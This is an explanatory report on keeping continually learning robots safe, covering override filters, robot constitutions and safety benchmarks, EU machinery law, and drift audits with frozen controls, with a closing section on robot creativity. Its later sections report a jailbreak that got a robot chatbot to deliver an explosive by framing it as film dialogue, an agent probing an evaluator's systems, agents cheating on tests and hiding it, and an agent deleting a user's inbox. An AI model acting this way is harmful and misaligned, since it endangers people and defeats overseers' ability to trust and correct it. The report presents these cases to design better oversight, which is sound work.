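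Training can cause this decline. Suppose the policy chooses a reckless swing, the filter substitutes a gentle one and the attempt succeeds. If the training program credits the success to the reckless swing, the policy learns to choose reckless swings. Recording the action the robot actually carried out removes the false credit. Designers can also subtract a little reward for each override, which makes overrides rarer but can push the policy toward dangers that the filter cannot detect. Either way, recording overrides separately from accidents is useful because it can reveal a slow change before anything breaks.

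### Turning back in time

A robot can also learn for itself when to turn back. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return everything to the start. The reset policy comes with a learned estimate, Q_reset(s,a), of how well it could recover after action a in state s. Before each action, the system checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < q_{\min}$$

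and if so it aborts the attempt and hands control to the reset policy. A robot pushing a mug towards the edge of a table would stop when its estimate of getting the mug back fell too low. In simulation, this greatly reduced the number of resets that people had to do.

The estimate comes from experience, so some mugs have to fall before it becomes reliable. The method therefore reduces repeated accidents more than first ones. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several networks to make the estimate, so that the robot could be more cautious where they disagreed. But networks trained on the same mugs may all be wrong about a wine glass.

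Han and colleagues describe a more recent system, CycleVLA, which predicts failure and backtracks at the boundaries between stages of a task. But recovery on real hardware is still far from reliable. Even FIND, which practises only reversible pairs of tasks, needed a person's help about every 12 minutes.

A robot's ability to return to its starting state is also a poor measure of harm. An arm can scald someone and still return easily to its starting pose. Conversely, cutting a zip tie and cooking an egg are irreversible, so a robot that always turned back before an irreversible step would never do either. Designers have to specify which irreversible changes the robot may make, which again requires them to list hazards in advance.

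### Rules in plain language

Many hazards are easier to describe in words than in equations. Isaac Asimov imagined robots that obeyed written laws in his 1942 story "Runaround", but for decades nobody could build one. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes a roboticist who complained in 2009 that the laws are in English and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" Language models made it possible to try building such robots. Engineers put a *robot constitution*, a set of rules for safe behaviour written in ordinary language, at the start of a model's instructions.

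Google DeepMind's AutoRT, published in 2024, ran a fleet of robots in office buildings. A language model proposed tasks based on what each robot could see, then checked them against rules that excluded, among other things, tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints grew too large, and a supervisor with a stop switch kept them in view.

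In the 2025 paper, a model-generated constitution raised the alignment score on the first ASIMOV benchmark, a test of safety judgement, from 68.7% to 80.6%. That is a real improvement, but 80.6% would be a poor score if the constitution were the only safeguard on a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, developed a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. They had AI models turn injury reports from American emergency departments into written scenarios and short videos. One report described a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. Human raters supplied the correct answers. Another 164 images test whether a model can apply a particular robot's limits. For example, if the instructions limit the robot to lifting 20 kilograms, the model must point only to objects the robot can safely lift.

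| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether that injury would be severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Judge the severity of injury after the action | 66% correct at best |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

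So the models were better at recognising danger in a description than at judging how an action would affect it. They were also worse at recognising risks when they watched a video instead of reading a text: GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell much less, though it may have had an advantage because Google's models had generated the scenarios and the videos.

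Knowing when to intervene matters as much as recognising the danger. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment in each video when a humanoid robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by up to 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. In 0.75 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 75 centimetres. Smaller models respond faster and can run on the robot itself, but they generally made more mistakes.

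All these models date from 2025, and the benchmark focuses on difficult cases, so the results do not measure how often a current robot would make such mistakes in a kitchen. Jindal and colleagues also found that models did better when they had more time to reason. Models trained on worked examples of such reasoning respected physical limits better than all the leading models did. A robot can easily take more time when choosing its next task, but not when it has to react quickly, such as when a child is reaching for its gripper.

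The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it measures whether a model refuses to call for unsafe movements, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google describes the release's reasoning model as its safest yet for robots, but the announcement contained no independent test results. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that such a test does not certify a whole robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when a person enters their area, but adds that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

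People can also get a language model to break its rules. In a case Penn Engineering describes, researchers got a robot's chatbot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. The same researchers recommend combining written rules, checks at several stages and training on safety data. Each layer then has to stop only what the others miss, as long as they do not share a weakness. For example, a written rule about hot water and a filter that slows the arm near hands will both fail if they depend on the same camera and it cannot detect steam.

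### What European law requires of machines that learn

Developers choose most of these safeguards themselves, but in the European Union some will soon be compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy, a description that fits a robot that keeps learning:

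- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check compliance.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A more general requirement forbids any change to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates itself while learning. Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must also assess any foreseeable hazards from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve.

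These rules suit a robot that learns to insert pins better than one that chooses its own goals. An engineer can easily define the pin-inserting robot's task and movement space. The manufacturer of a robot that chooses its own goals might try to define the task as "tidying the kitchen", but the regulation does not define "task", so it is unclear how broad a task can be. The duty to assess foreseeable hazards has the same weakness as a filter, because it cannot cover a hazard that nobody foresaw.

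An independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. If a machine has such a safety system built in, the body must assess only that system. Suppose a robot learns to stack plates while a fixed, conventional device limits its force. Its learning does not by itself require outside assessment, so the manufacturer can check the machine internally unless it belongs to another listed category. If the robot instead relies on a self-adjusting neural network to detect people and stop, that network needs outside assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep the safety system fixed and let only the policy learn, which is also sensible engineering.

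The regulation also excludes machines designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers most of the experimental robots that practise unsupervised today. It excludes household appliances covered by certain other European laws on electrical and radio equipment too, so the rules for a home robot may depend on whether it counts as an appliance.

### Learning after the sale

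The EU's AI Act has two rules specifically for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. One of them, Article 15, requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A robot that trains on half-inserted pins because its own judge accepted them as successes is a fair example of this feedback loop.

The other rule, in *Article 43*, is that a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. *Recital 128* explains that this covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. For instance, a provider could document that a robot will adjust its grip force between 5 and 20 newtons, and the robot could then learn within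 that range without a new assessment. Open-ended learning fits this exemption badly because its purpose is to produce skills that nobody determined in advance.

Neither rule now applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains the rule on feedback loops, but they need not reflect Article 43, which contains the exemption for planned learning.

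The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification likewise excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. An unplanned change counts only if it both creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk and requires new guards or similar protective measures. A robot that gradually learns to move faster near people might or might not meet that test.

### Standards for industrial and humanoid robots

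Technical standards turn such general duties into measurements. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066:2016 gives guidance on limiting power and force in robots that work beside people. Jindal and colleagues drew on both for their test of physical limits, but noted that both were written for traditional automation. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Humanoids need further standards because cutting the power makes most factory arms safe but makes a walking robot fall over, possibly onto someone. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. There is less guidance on learning itself. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation, although the regulation's safety requirements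 apply in full. Until such standards exist, manufacturers may rely on those adopted under the AI Act where they cover the same requirements.

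## What oversight would detect drift, and how much of it needs people?

If a robot keeps learning after it is inspected and put to work, the inspector's findings gradually become out of date. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Sheth and colleagues argue more generally that an open-ended system may produce something unsafe later even if people correctly judge it safe today.

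### Why a certificate runs out

Suppose an inspector at time t has a model M_t of the system, based on everything it has produced so far. Let h(A) be the harm from an artifact A, such as a robot's new skill. The inspector's estimate of the risk from the artifact at a later time u is

$$R_t(A_u) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A_u) \mid M_t\big]$$

and the inspector accepts the artifact if this is no more than some threshold ε. Certification fails if

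$$R_t(A_u) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_v) \quad \text{for some } t < u < v$$

In words, one future skill passes and a still later one does not.

Open-endedness alone does not make the failure condition hold. The novelty condition, which Sheth and colleagues take from Hughes and colleagues, implies only that some later artifact will always be harder to predict than the present ones. A robot folding paper in a sealed cell could keep making ever more surprising shapes without hurting anyone, so the failure condition would never hold. Sheth and colleagues grant that their parallel condition for alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability, because it also needs a notion of human values. The failure condition does not follow from novelty and learnability either, because it needs a notion of harm.

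The argument is missing the premise that more surprising skills tend to be riskier. It also needs the surprises to become large enough to push the risk above ε, because prediction errors can keep rising without ever passing a limit (1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on stay below 2). This is plausible for a kitchen robot that may open any cupboard, since new skills bring new objects, including knives, but it is implausible for the paper-folding robot. A physical barrier that limits the possible harm can therefore block the argument's conclusion even while the robot keeps learning surprising skills.

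The formula also misses the most worrying case, in which a skill that the inspector rated as safe, or never imagined, does harm. Both risks in the formula are the inspector's estimates at time t, so the condition is met only if the inspector already expects trouble from the later skill.

The argument still implies that a certificate can cover only one version of a robot, in known surroundings, doing a known range of jobs, and that it lapses when any of these changes. The robot therefore needs testing for as long as it keeps learning, even if open-ended systems do not inevitably become dangerous.

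### An audit that the learner cannot use

A hypothetical workshop robot began with pin insertion and now has 20 assembly skills. Its judge scores each attempt from video, and the robot updates itself every night. Its engineers tested the reward on labelled attempts before training, as Luo and colleagues recommend, but that test covered only the starting policy's behaviour.

An independent audit needs its own measurement of the result. The engineers could build a test block with a depth gauge under each hole and connect the gauges to a computer that the robot's software cannot reach. Han and colleagues recommend keeping such an audit outside the update loop, so that neither the readings nor the final score helps produce the next version. They warn that a score becomes part of development as soon as it influences later updates, even if the trials behind it stay hidden.

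A small calculation shows why. Suppose the training program produces 20 versions overnight, each with a true success rate of 95%, and the engineers try each one 60 times and keep the best. The chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is

$$1-\big(1-0.95^{60}\big)^{20} \approx 0.61$$

The version that does best in a set of trials may look flawless even if it is no better than the others. Engineers can use those trials to choose a version, but they need new trials to find out how good it is.

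Even a separate audit leaks some information, because the engineers undo an update that fails it. A robot that never stops learning needs repeated audits, so the engineers should also replace the test parts and layouts from time to time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, similarly uses private test items so that they stay out of training data.

The engineers may want to train on the depth gauge as well, since it is more accurate than the video judge. That would probably improve the robot, but they would then need some other measurement for the audit, such as pulling on the pin to check that it stays in.

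Separating the computers matters most when the improver includes agents that write code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The agent taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but only because the systems were well secured. ENPIRE's coding agents also have unrestricted internet access, so a password file on the same network would be poor protection for a robot's audit.

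### Measuring the failure instead of the picture

A second camera with a second vision model may repeat the judge's mistake. Han and colleagues recommend measuring force, touch or object position, depending on which failure the image could hide.

| Failure | What the camera may show | What the audit can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pin only half inserted | A pin lined up with its hole | Depth at the bottom of the hole |
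| Wrong drawer opened | An open drawer | Position of every drawer |
| Cup cracked on the far side | An intact cup | Weight of water left after five minutes |
| Screw too loose | A screw head in place | Torque needed to turn it |

Gauges go wrong too, so the engineers should test them regularly on parts that they know to be good or bad.

They can also plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the robot takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for software agents by embedding detectable loopholes in programming tasks, so that a program can reliably identify the agents that exploit them. For the workshop robot, a collar around one of the holes could hide the last few millimetres of the pin from the camera, with a switch at the bottom of the hole. A robot that has learned to stop when the picture looks right would not press the switch. Such traps give clear results,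 but each one tests only for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of.

### A frozen copy as a control

If the audit score falls, engineers need to know whether learning made the robot worse or something else changed. Han and colleagues suggest testing a frozen copy of the learner alongside the current version. The frozen copy's policy, memory and skills stay the same, so a fall in its score must come from the surroundings, the robot's body or the measurement.

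| Frozen copy | Current version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds steady | Falls | Learning has made the robot worse |
| Falls | Falls as much | The workshop, the robot's body or the gauge has changed |
| Falls | Holds steady | Learning has made up for such a change |
| Holds steady | Holds steady | Nothing has drifted that this test can detect |

The frozen copy and the current version should alternate within the same session. Motors warm up and parts wear during testing, so running all the frozen copy's trials in the morning and all the current version's in the afternoon would test them under different conditions. The comparison also needs many trials. If the frozen copy fails 2 of 180 trials and the current version fails 9 of 180, the difference is 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 7.4.

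A frozen copy cannot serve as a control for skills that the robot learned after engineers saved the copy. They can save another copy when each new skill first passes its audit, but they should keep the old ones. If they replaced the control every month, a decline of half a point a month would never look like more than half a point.

For a robot that also revises its own training procedure, Han and colleagues suggest another control that keeps learning with the old procedure. Comparing the two can show whether the revision helped, but the control needs robot time for practice as well as tests.

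### Old skills and human rescues

After an update to one skill, the audit has to retest the others and report each result separately. If one of the 20 skills falls from 99% to 19%, the average falls by only 4 points, and an improvement in another skill could hide even that drop. The engineers should give the robot its instructions in the usual way during these tests instead of running each stored policy directly. Otherwise the tests would miss a skill that still works but is no longer selected by the robot, or one that a new note in its memory overrides.

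Engineers also have to record every intervention. Suppose a robot succeeds in 171 of 180 trials and a person stops the arm in the other nine. The success rate is 100% if the engineers leave out the interrupted trials and 95% if they count them as failures. Han and colleagues recommend fixing the rules for aborted trials and failed resets in advance, so that nobody is tempted to excuse a bad result afterwards. The records should cover both rescues by people and overrides by safety filters, which is more than the log of safety-related decisions that European law will require.

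### How many trials does it take to notice a fall?

Suppose that pin insertion used to succeed 99% of the time and the engineers want to know if it has fallen to 95%. The robot then fails five times as often, but both kinds of failure are rare enough that a short test can easily mislead. If the success rate is p and the alarm goes off at c or more failures in n independent trials, then

$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{\,n-k}$$

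The simplest rule is to raise the alarm at any failure. If the robot succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of an alarm is 1 − pⁿ. With 59 trials, this rule detects a drop to 95% success 95% of the time, but it also gives a false alarm 45% of the time when the success rate is still 99%. A longer test that allows a few failures distinguishes the two cases much better.

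| Rule | False alarms at 99% success | Missed falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure in 59 trials | 45% | 5% |
| Five or more failures in 180 trials | 4% | 5% |
| The same, confirmed by a second 180 trials | 0.1% | 10% |

At a minute per trial, the 180-trial test takes three hours. Testing all 20 skills takes 60 hours, which is too long to repeat after every nightly update and would use more than a third of the robot's time even if done weekly. With a 4% chance of a false alarm for each skill, about half of all complete rounds would contain at least one. Confirming each alarm with a second test reduces that to about 2.5%, but misses more real drops in performance.

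Each round also needs human labour. At FIND's rate of 30 rescues in 456 attempts, auditing one skill would take about 12 rescues, and a complete round would take nearly 240.

Several changes would reduce the cost:

- **Stopping at the fifth failure.** A skill that has fallen to 95% reaches its fifth failure after 100 trials on average, and one that has fallen to 80% after 25. Large falls are therefore cheap to detect, and the full 180 trials are mostly spent confirming that nothing is wrong.
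- **Counting single tries.** If a trial allows eight independent tries, a fall from 99% to 95% means that success on a single try has fallen from about 44% to 31%. The engineers could detect that with about 160 single tries, compared with about 400 in the 180 complete trials.
- **Using ordinary work.** Gauges in the production fixtures turn every job into an audit trial, as long as the learner never receives the readings. But ordinary jobs do not test skills that the robot seldom uses or avoids.
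- **Updating less often.** Ten nights of learning in one release need one round of tests instead of ten, although it is then harder to tell which night caused a problem.

The calculation optimistically assumes that trials are independent, but Han and colleagues warn that trials sharing a task, robot or site may not be. If the robot works in sessions of ten trials and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, 180 trials provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. Spreading the trials over more days and batches of parts reduces this loss.

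Detecting a slow decline requires comparing each version of the robot with a fixed standard. Suppose the success rate starts at 99% and falls by half a percentage point a week. Reliably distinguishing each version from the previous one would take more than 10,000 trials of each. Week-to-week comparisons would therefore probably pass every version, and after eight weeks the success rate would be 95%. If the 180-trial test instead compares each version with the original 99%, it has a good chance of detecting the decline by then.

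### Releasing a version, and taking it back

The audit cannot test everything, so a new version should start where its mistakes do little damage. It could spend a day on the test block, then a day assembling cheap parts with someone nearby, and only then work overnight. A version that ruins 4% of parts would ruin, on average, two in a trial run of 50 and 20 in a normal day of 500. Sheth and colleagues also suggest a limit on how much successive artifacts may differ. For this robot, that could mean at most one new skill per release, so that its engineers know what to test and where to look if an old skill gets worse.

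Returning a robot to an earlier version can take more than restoring an old policy, because compatible versions of the model, memory, tools and controller may have to be restored together, according to Han and colleagues. Suppose that in June the robot's policy began to stop short and its memory gained a note to press harder. If the engineers restore May's policy but leave June's note, the robot will press too hard and bend the pins. They should also restore the judge if it has changed, and remove June's half insertions from the training data, or the next night's training could produce the same fault. The restored combination then needs a fresh test, because the rollback does not return the robot's body to its May condition.

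The engineers need to keep enough old versions to cover the time it takes to notice a problem. The nightly rule changes in the agent OpenClaw went unnoticed for two weeks. If one of 14 nightly updates caused a lasting drop in performance, the engineers can find it by testing the middle version, then repeatedly halving the range. That takes at most four tests of 180 trials each, or 12 hours in total.

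Software agents also show why the stop mechanism should be outside the learner. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was told to ask before acting on a user's email. It lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory, and began deleting the inbox. The user could not stop it remotely. For a robot, a switch that works regardless of what is in its memory would be much safer than a written rule to stop when asked.

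### Why the robot's own report does not count

Having the robot report its own performance would take almost no extra work, but the report would come from the same camera and judge that produced the training signal. If the judge accepts half-inserted pins, the robot will report them as successes, even without any intent to deceive.

Language-model agents add another problem, because they can exploit a test and present the result as ordinary success. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which software agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, it listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates on the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini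 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are rough; Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

According to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in one run deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An audit that relied on the agent's account would have missed the loss.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. AISI's researchers used an automated monitor to find cheating in hacking tests, then asked the models about it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models, with 475 runs each. The models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.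 The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, so reading that reasoning is not a sufficient check.

Cheating can badly inflate results that aren't checked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of trials on another hacking benchmark but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

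These results all come from software, and hacking tests may well lead to more shortcuts than assembly work does. The results apply most directly to robots that are improved by a coding agent, as in ENPIRE. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate suggests that choosing the model carefully helps a great deal, but the engineers would still need an audit to find the remaining cases.

A robot's report is useful when it describes a problem. In Wang's kitchen experiment, for example, the coding agents' objections exposed faults in the evaluator. Engineers can reasonably investigate when a robot reports a problem, without closing the investigation just because the robot reports success.

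### What still needs a person

Most of the scheme can run automatically once people have set it up. After that, people are needed mainly for decisions that can't be made by measurement.

| Part of the audit | What a program can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Measure depth, force and position in every trial | Decide what counts as success |
| Old skills | Repeat the tests and compare them with a fixed standard | Decide which losses are acceptable |
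| Alarms | Block a release and restore the last good version | Find the cause and decide when to resume |
| Harms outside the tests | Flag unusual attempts | Recognise that something harmful has happened |
| Scope | Enforce the present limits | Approve a new room, tool or kind of object |

What counts as success can't be decided just once, because new skills raise new cases. For example, a pin can be at full depth but scratched. Whether the scratch matters depends on how the customer will use the pin, and the robot's data may contain nothing about that.

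User reports about software agents suggest that a list of harms can be very incomplete. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and sorts them with a language model. Only 6.0% were labelled "reward hacking", while 43.1% were labelled "other misalignment", a catch-all category. Nobody has verified the reports, and one report can have several labels, so the figures do not measure how common each problem is. But many users evidently noticed problems that fitted no specific category, and an audit that looked only for reward hacking would have missed most of these.

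People do not have to watch every attempt to notice such things. Sheth and colleagues recommend layers of oversight, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable or more expensive supervisor. Suppose the workshop robot makes 500 attempts a day and the monitor flags 25. A person could review those, plus a random 20 of the rest to look for problems the monitor missed. At 20 seconds a clip, this would take about 15 minutes a day. If 1% of the unflagged attempts show a problem that a person would recognise, the reviewer has about a 75% chance of seeing one within a week and 94% within two.

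Audits of a robot's work with pins and screws provide little evidence about whether it should use a soldering iron, so approving a wider scope is a separate decision. Someone has to judge whether the benefit justifies a new kind of risk, and take responsibility for that judgement. The request for approval should come before the robot practises with the new tool, because its first attempt may cause harm.

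### Is human review too weak or too slow?

Human reviewers are an imperfect safeguard. Efroni notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. AISI's staff read the records of all their published capability evaluations, but they can say only that, to the best of their knowledge, they have missed no cheating. The institute also warns that its current methods may work less well as models become more capable. In a workshop, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good clips may stop looking closely, and even an attentive reviewer cannot see a crack on the far side of a cup.

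In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases of reward hacking in programming tasks. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. One could reasonably ask why people should review anything that such a judge could review faster.

Oversight needs people partly to establish how far an automated judge can be trusted. Gabor and colleagues compared their detection methods with human review as well as with one another, and AISI estimated how much its monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. Ambiguous cases also often require a decision about what the rules should be, which improving the judge's accuracy does not settle.

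Because human review is weak, it makes sense to test the reviewers too. The engineers can mix 20 known failures into the clips. If a reviewer finds only 16, the engineers know that the review misses about a fifth of such failures and can change how it is done. They can also show the reviewer the depth and force readings, which is likely to help more than asking the reviewer to concentrate.

Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that keep learning alongside the system they supervise. These overseers could adapt to new skills faster than people could, but they could also drift with the robot. They would therefore need a fixed, human-labelled anchor like the one Iacob and colleagues use for their judges.

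The objection about speed is stronger. People cannot investigate a new version every night, and AISI expects rapid releases to put evaluators under pressure to skip checks. However, the urgent parts of the scheme do not need a person. A program can stop the arm or block a release within milliseconds, and the robot can keep working with last week's version while someone investigates. Waiting usually just delays an improvement, but if the old version has a dangerous fault, the robot should stop working until the repair passes its tests.

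Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. This holds when testing capacity is fixed. If a workshop has three hours a day for audits and each skill needs 180 trials, it can audit about one skill a day, however many the robot invents. But the trade-off seems too strong as a universal law, because a better gauge can make testing faster without making the robot less safe or less inventive.

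This need not remove the benefit of open-ended learning, because a robot can practise far more skills than it uses around people. Inside a closed cell with cheap parts and firm limits on force, it could try out ten new skills a night, and the engineers would have to audit only those they want to use outside the cell.

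## What would count as creativity in a robot?

A robot that tries out ten new skills a night will sometimes find one that nobody expected. Whether that counts as creativity depends on the definition, and researchers had proposed about 50 by 1988, according to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024). Most discussions now start from a "standard definition" that Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger in 2012 distilled from earlier work, which requires a product or process to be both new and valuable. The requirement of value excludes original nonsense, such as a robot waving its arm in a random pattern that nobody has seen before.

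Suppose a two-armed kitchen robot has to open a jar of jam. Its gripper slips whenever it tries to twist the lid, because the vacuum inside holds the lid down. After several failures, it pushes the tip of a spoon under the rim, which lets air in, and the lid turns easily. Nobody programmed or demonstrated this method. It is new to the robot and it works, so it seems to meet the standard definition of creativity, but the main theories differ on whether meeting that definition is enough.

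### New to whom, and by what route?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history. The spoon method is new only to the robot, since cooks have used it for generations. The University of Montpellier's *Teaching Robots to Improvise (Using Tools)* describes a robot that looked for a tool when obstacles blocked its path to a bucket, found a cleaning stick and used it to pick the bucket up. That method was also new only to the robot. To be creative in the historical sense, a robot would have to open the jar in a way that no person or machine had used before.

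Boden also described three ways to form a new idea. The first is to combine familiar things. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) includes two tasks of this sort, in which a robot has to make a tool from available materials or adapt an existing one to lift a cube or press a button.

The second route is to explore the possibilities within a fixed set of rules. The robot dog on the play mat did this when it tried variations of its built-in biting and bashing movements.

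The third is to transform the space by changing its rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. If the kitchen robot could only command positions, it might build a new kind of action, "press until the resistance drops". It could then search for methods that it had been unable to represent. *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) proposes a slow learning cycle for this purpose. The robot would carry out known behaviour in one loop, learn new behaviour in a second, and build new descriptions of its situation and new kinds of action in a third. Boden treats surprise as a third requirement for creativity, and she thinks only transformation can produce the most radical surprise.

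Whether a robot is exploring a space or transforming it depends on which space is meant. An arm with seven joints, ten possible commands for each joint and 50 moments at which to give them has 10³⁵⁰ possible movements. These already include every way the arm could open a jar at this level of detail, so in that sense a robot never transforms its space. The distinction makes more sense for the much smaller space that a robot can search in practice, which a new kind of action can greatly change.

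### Creativity that serves the robot itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory locates the value of a creative act in what the creator learns. He extended his work on learning progress into an account of creativity as the search for data that improve one's own compression of the world. Let h be everything the robot has recorded, and L(p,h) the number of bits it needs to store that record with the model p. The reward for improving the model is

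$$r = L(p_{\text{old}}, h) - L(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Suppose the robot has tried to twist open 100 jars and succeeded with half of them. If it sees no pattern, recording the results takes 100 bits, one for each jar. Then the hiss it hears when it pries a lid with a spoon leads it to a rule that lids with a sunken centre are stuck and the others turn. If the rule is right for 95 of the 100 jars, recording the results takes only about 29 bits. Storing the rule might take another 20, so the robot's reward for the discovery is about 51 bits. Because the formula covers the whole record, the robot can't gain extra reward by forgetting the rule and relearning it.

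By this standard, prying at the lid was creative because it produced the data that revealed the rule. Opening a second jar the same way would score almost nothing, which fits the ordinary view that repeating a trick is not creative. But a robot that worked out the rule and left the jar shut would score the full 51 bits, while one that got the lid off by luck and learned nothing would score zero. The theory therefore describes a curious scientist better than a useful kitchen robot. Soros and colleagues judge that it has won little approval. They also criticise an attempt to use it to link creativity to open-endedness, arguing that some creativity has nothing to do with beauty or compression.

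Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, would ask the robot why it acted as it did. They imagine a machine that must always answer truthfully, and try the question on The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits. The program chose its style to suit a mood it took from a newspaper article. It read the newspaper because its programmer told it to, in order to give it a backstory that would make it seem more creative. The kitchen robot's answers would also lead back to somebody else, either the owner who asked for jam or the engineer who wrote its curiosity reward.

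To stop this regress, Guckelsberger and colleagues ground an agent's goals in maintaining its own existence. The agent must produce and sustain its own identity, as a living cell does, and must adjust its behaviour when it is close to breaking down. Unfamiliar disturbances then force it to find responses that are new and valuable to it. They call this *adaptive creativity* and conclude that every living thing has it. They argue that a machine needs goals of its own to be creative *in its own right*, without denying that people can reasonably call other machines creative.

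One candidate for such a goal is *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it senses next:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here s is the agent's present state, A is its action, S′ is its next sensor reading, and I is the information that the action carries about the reading. If each action always has the same result in a given state, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot with its gripper stuck in a jar might be able to bring about only two results (1 bit), but 32 (5 bits) once it is free. A robot trying to increase E would therefore have a reason to open or remove the jar, even if it had been told nothing about jars.

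However, an engineer can write an empowerment reward as easily as a curiosity reward, so the robot's reasons for acting might still come from the engineer. Guckelsberger and colleagues reply, in effect, that empowerment is tied to the agent's own survival, while curiosity need not be. That difference is real but weak for a robot that a technician can recharge and restart. Tying creativity to survival also leaves out much of human creativity, since a new jam recipe seldom helps the cook survive, and they acknowledge a large gap between their minimal agents and people. A robot with this kind of independence would also be harder to oversee, because it would have its own reason to avoid the stop switch.

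### Creativity as coping with the unforeseen

Roboticists have a more practical reason to want a definition. Doncieux (2016), in *Creativity*, points out that a robot's performance in a known environment is a poor guide to its performance in a new one. A robot that handles boxes may fail with balls of the same size, and a change in the light may cause errors in its vision. He therefore proposes a criterion based on creativity for comparing robots that will face situations their designers did not foresee. According to the 2020 paper, creativity requires both novelty and adaptation, meaning that the behaviour is new and fulfils a goal.

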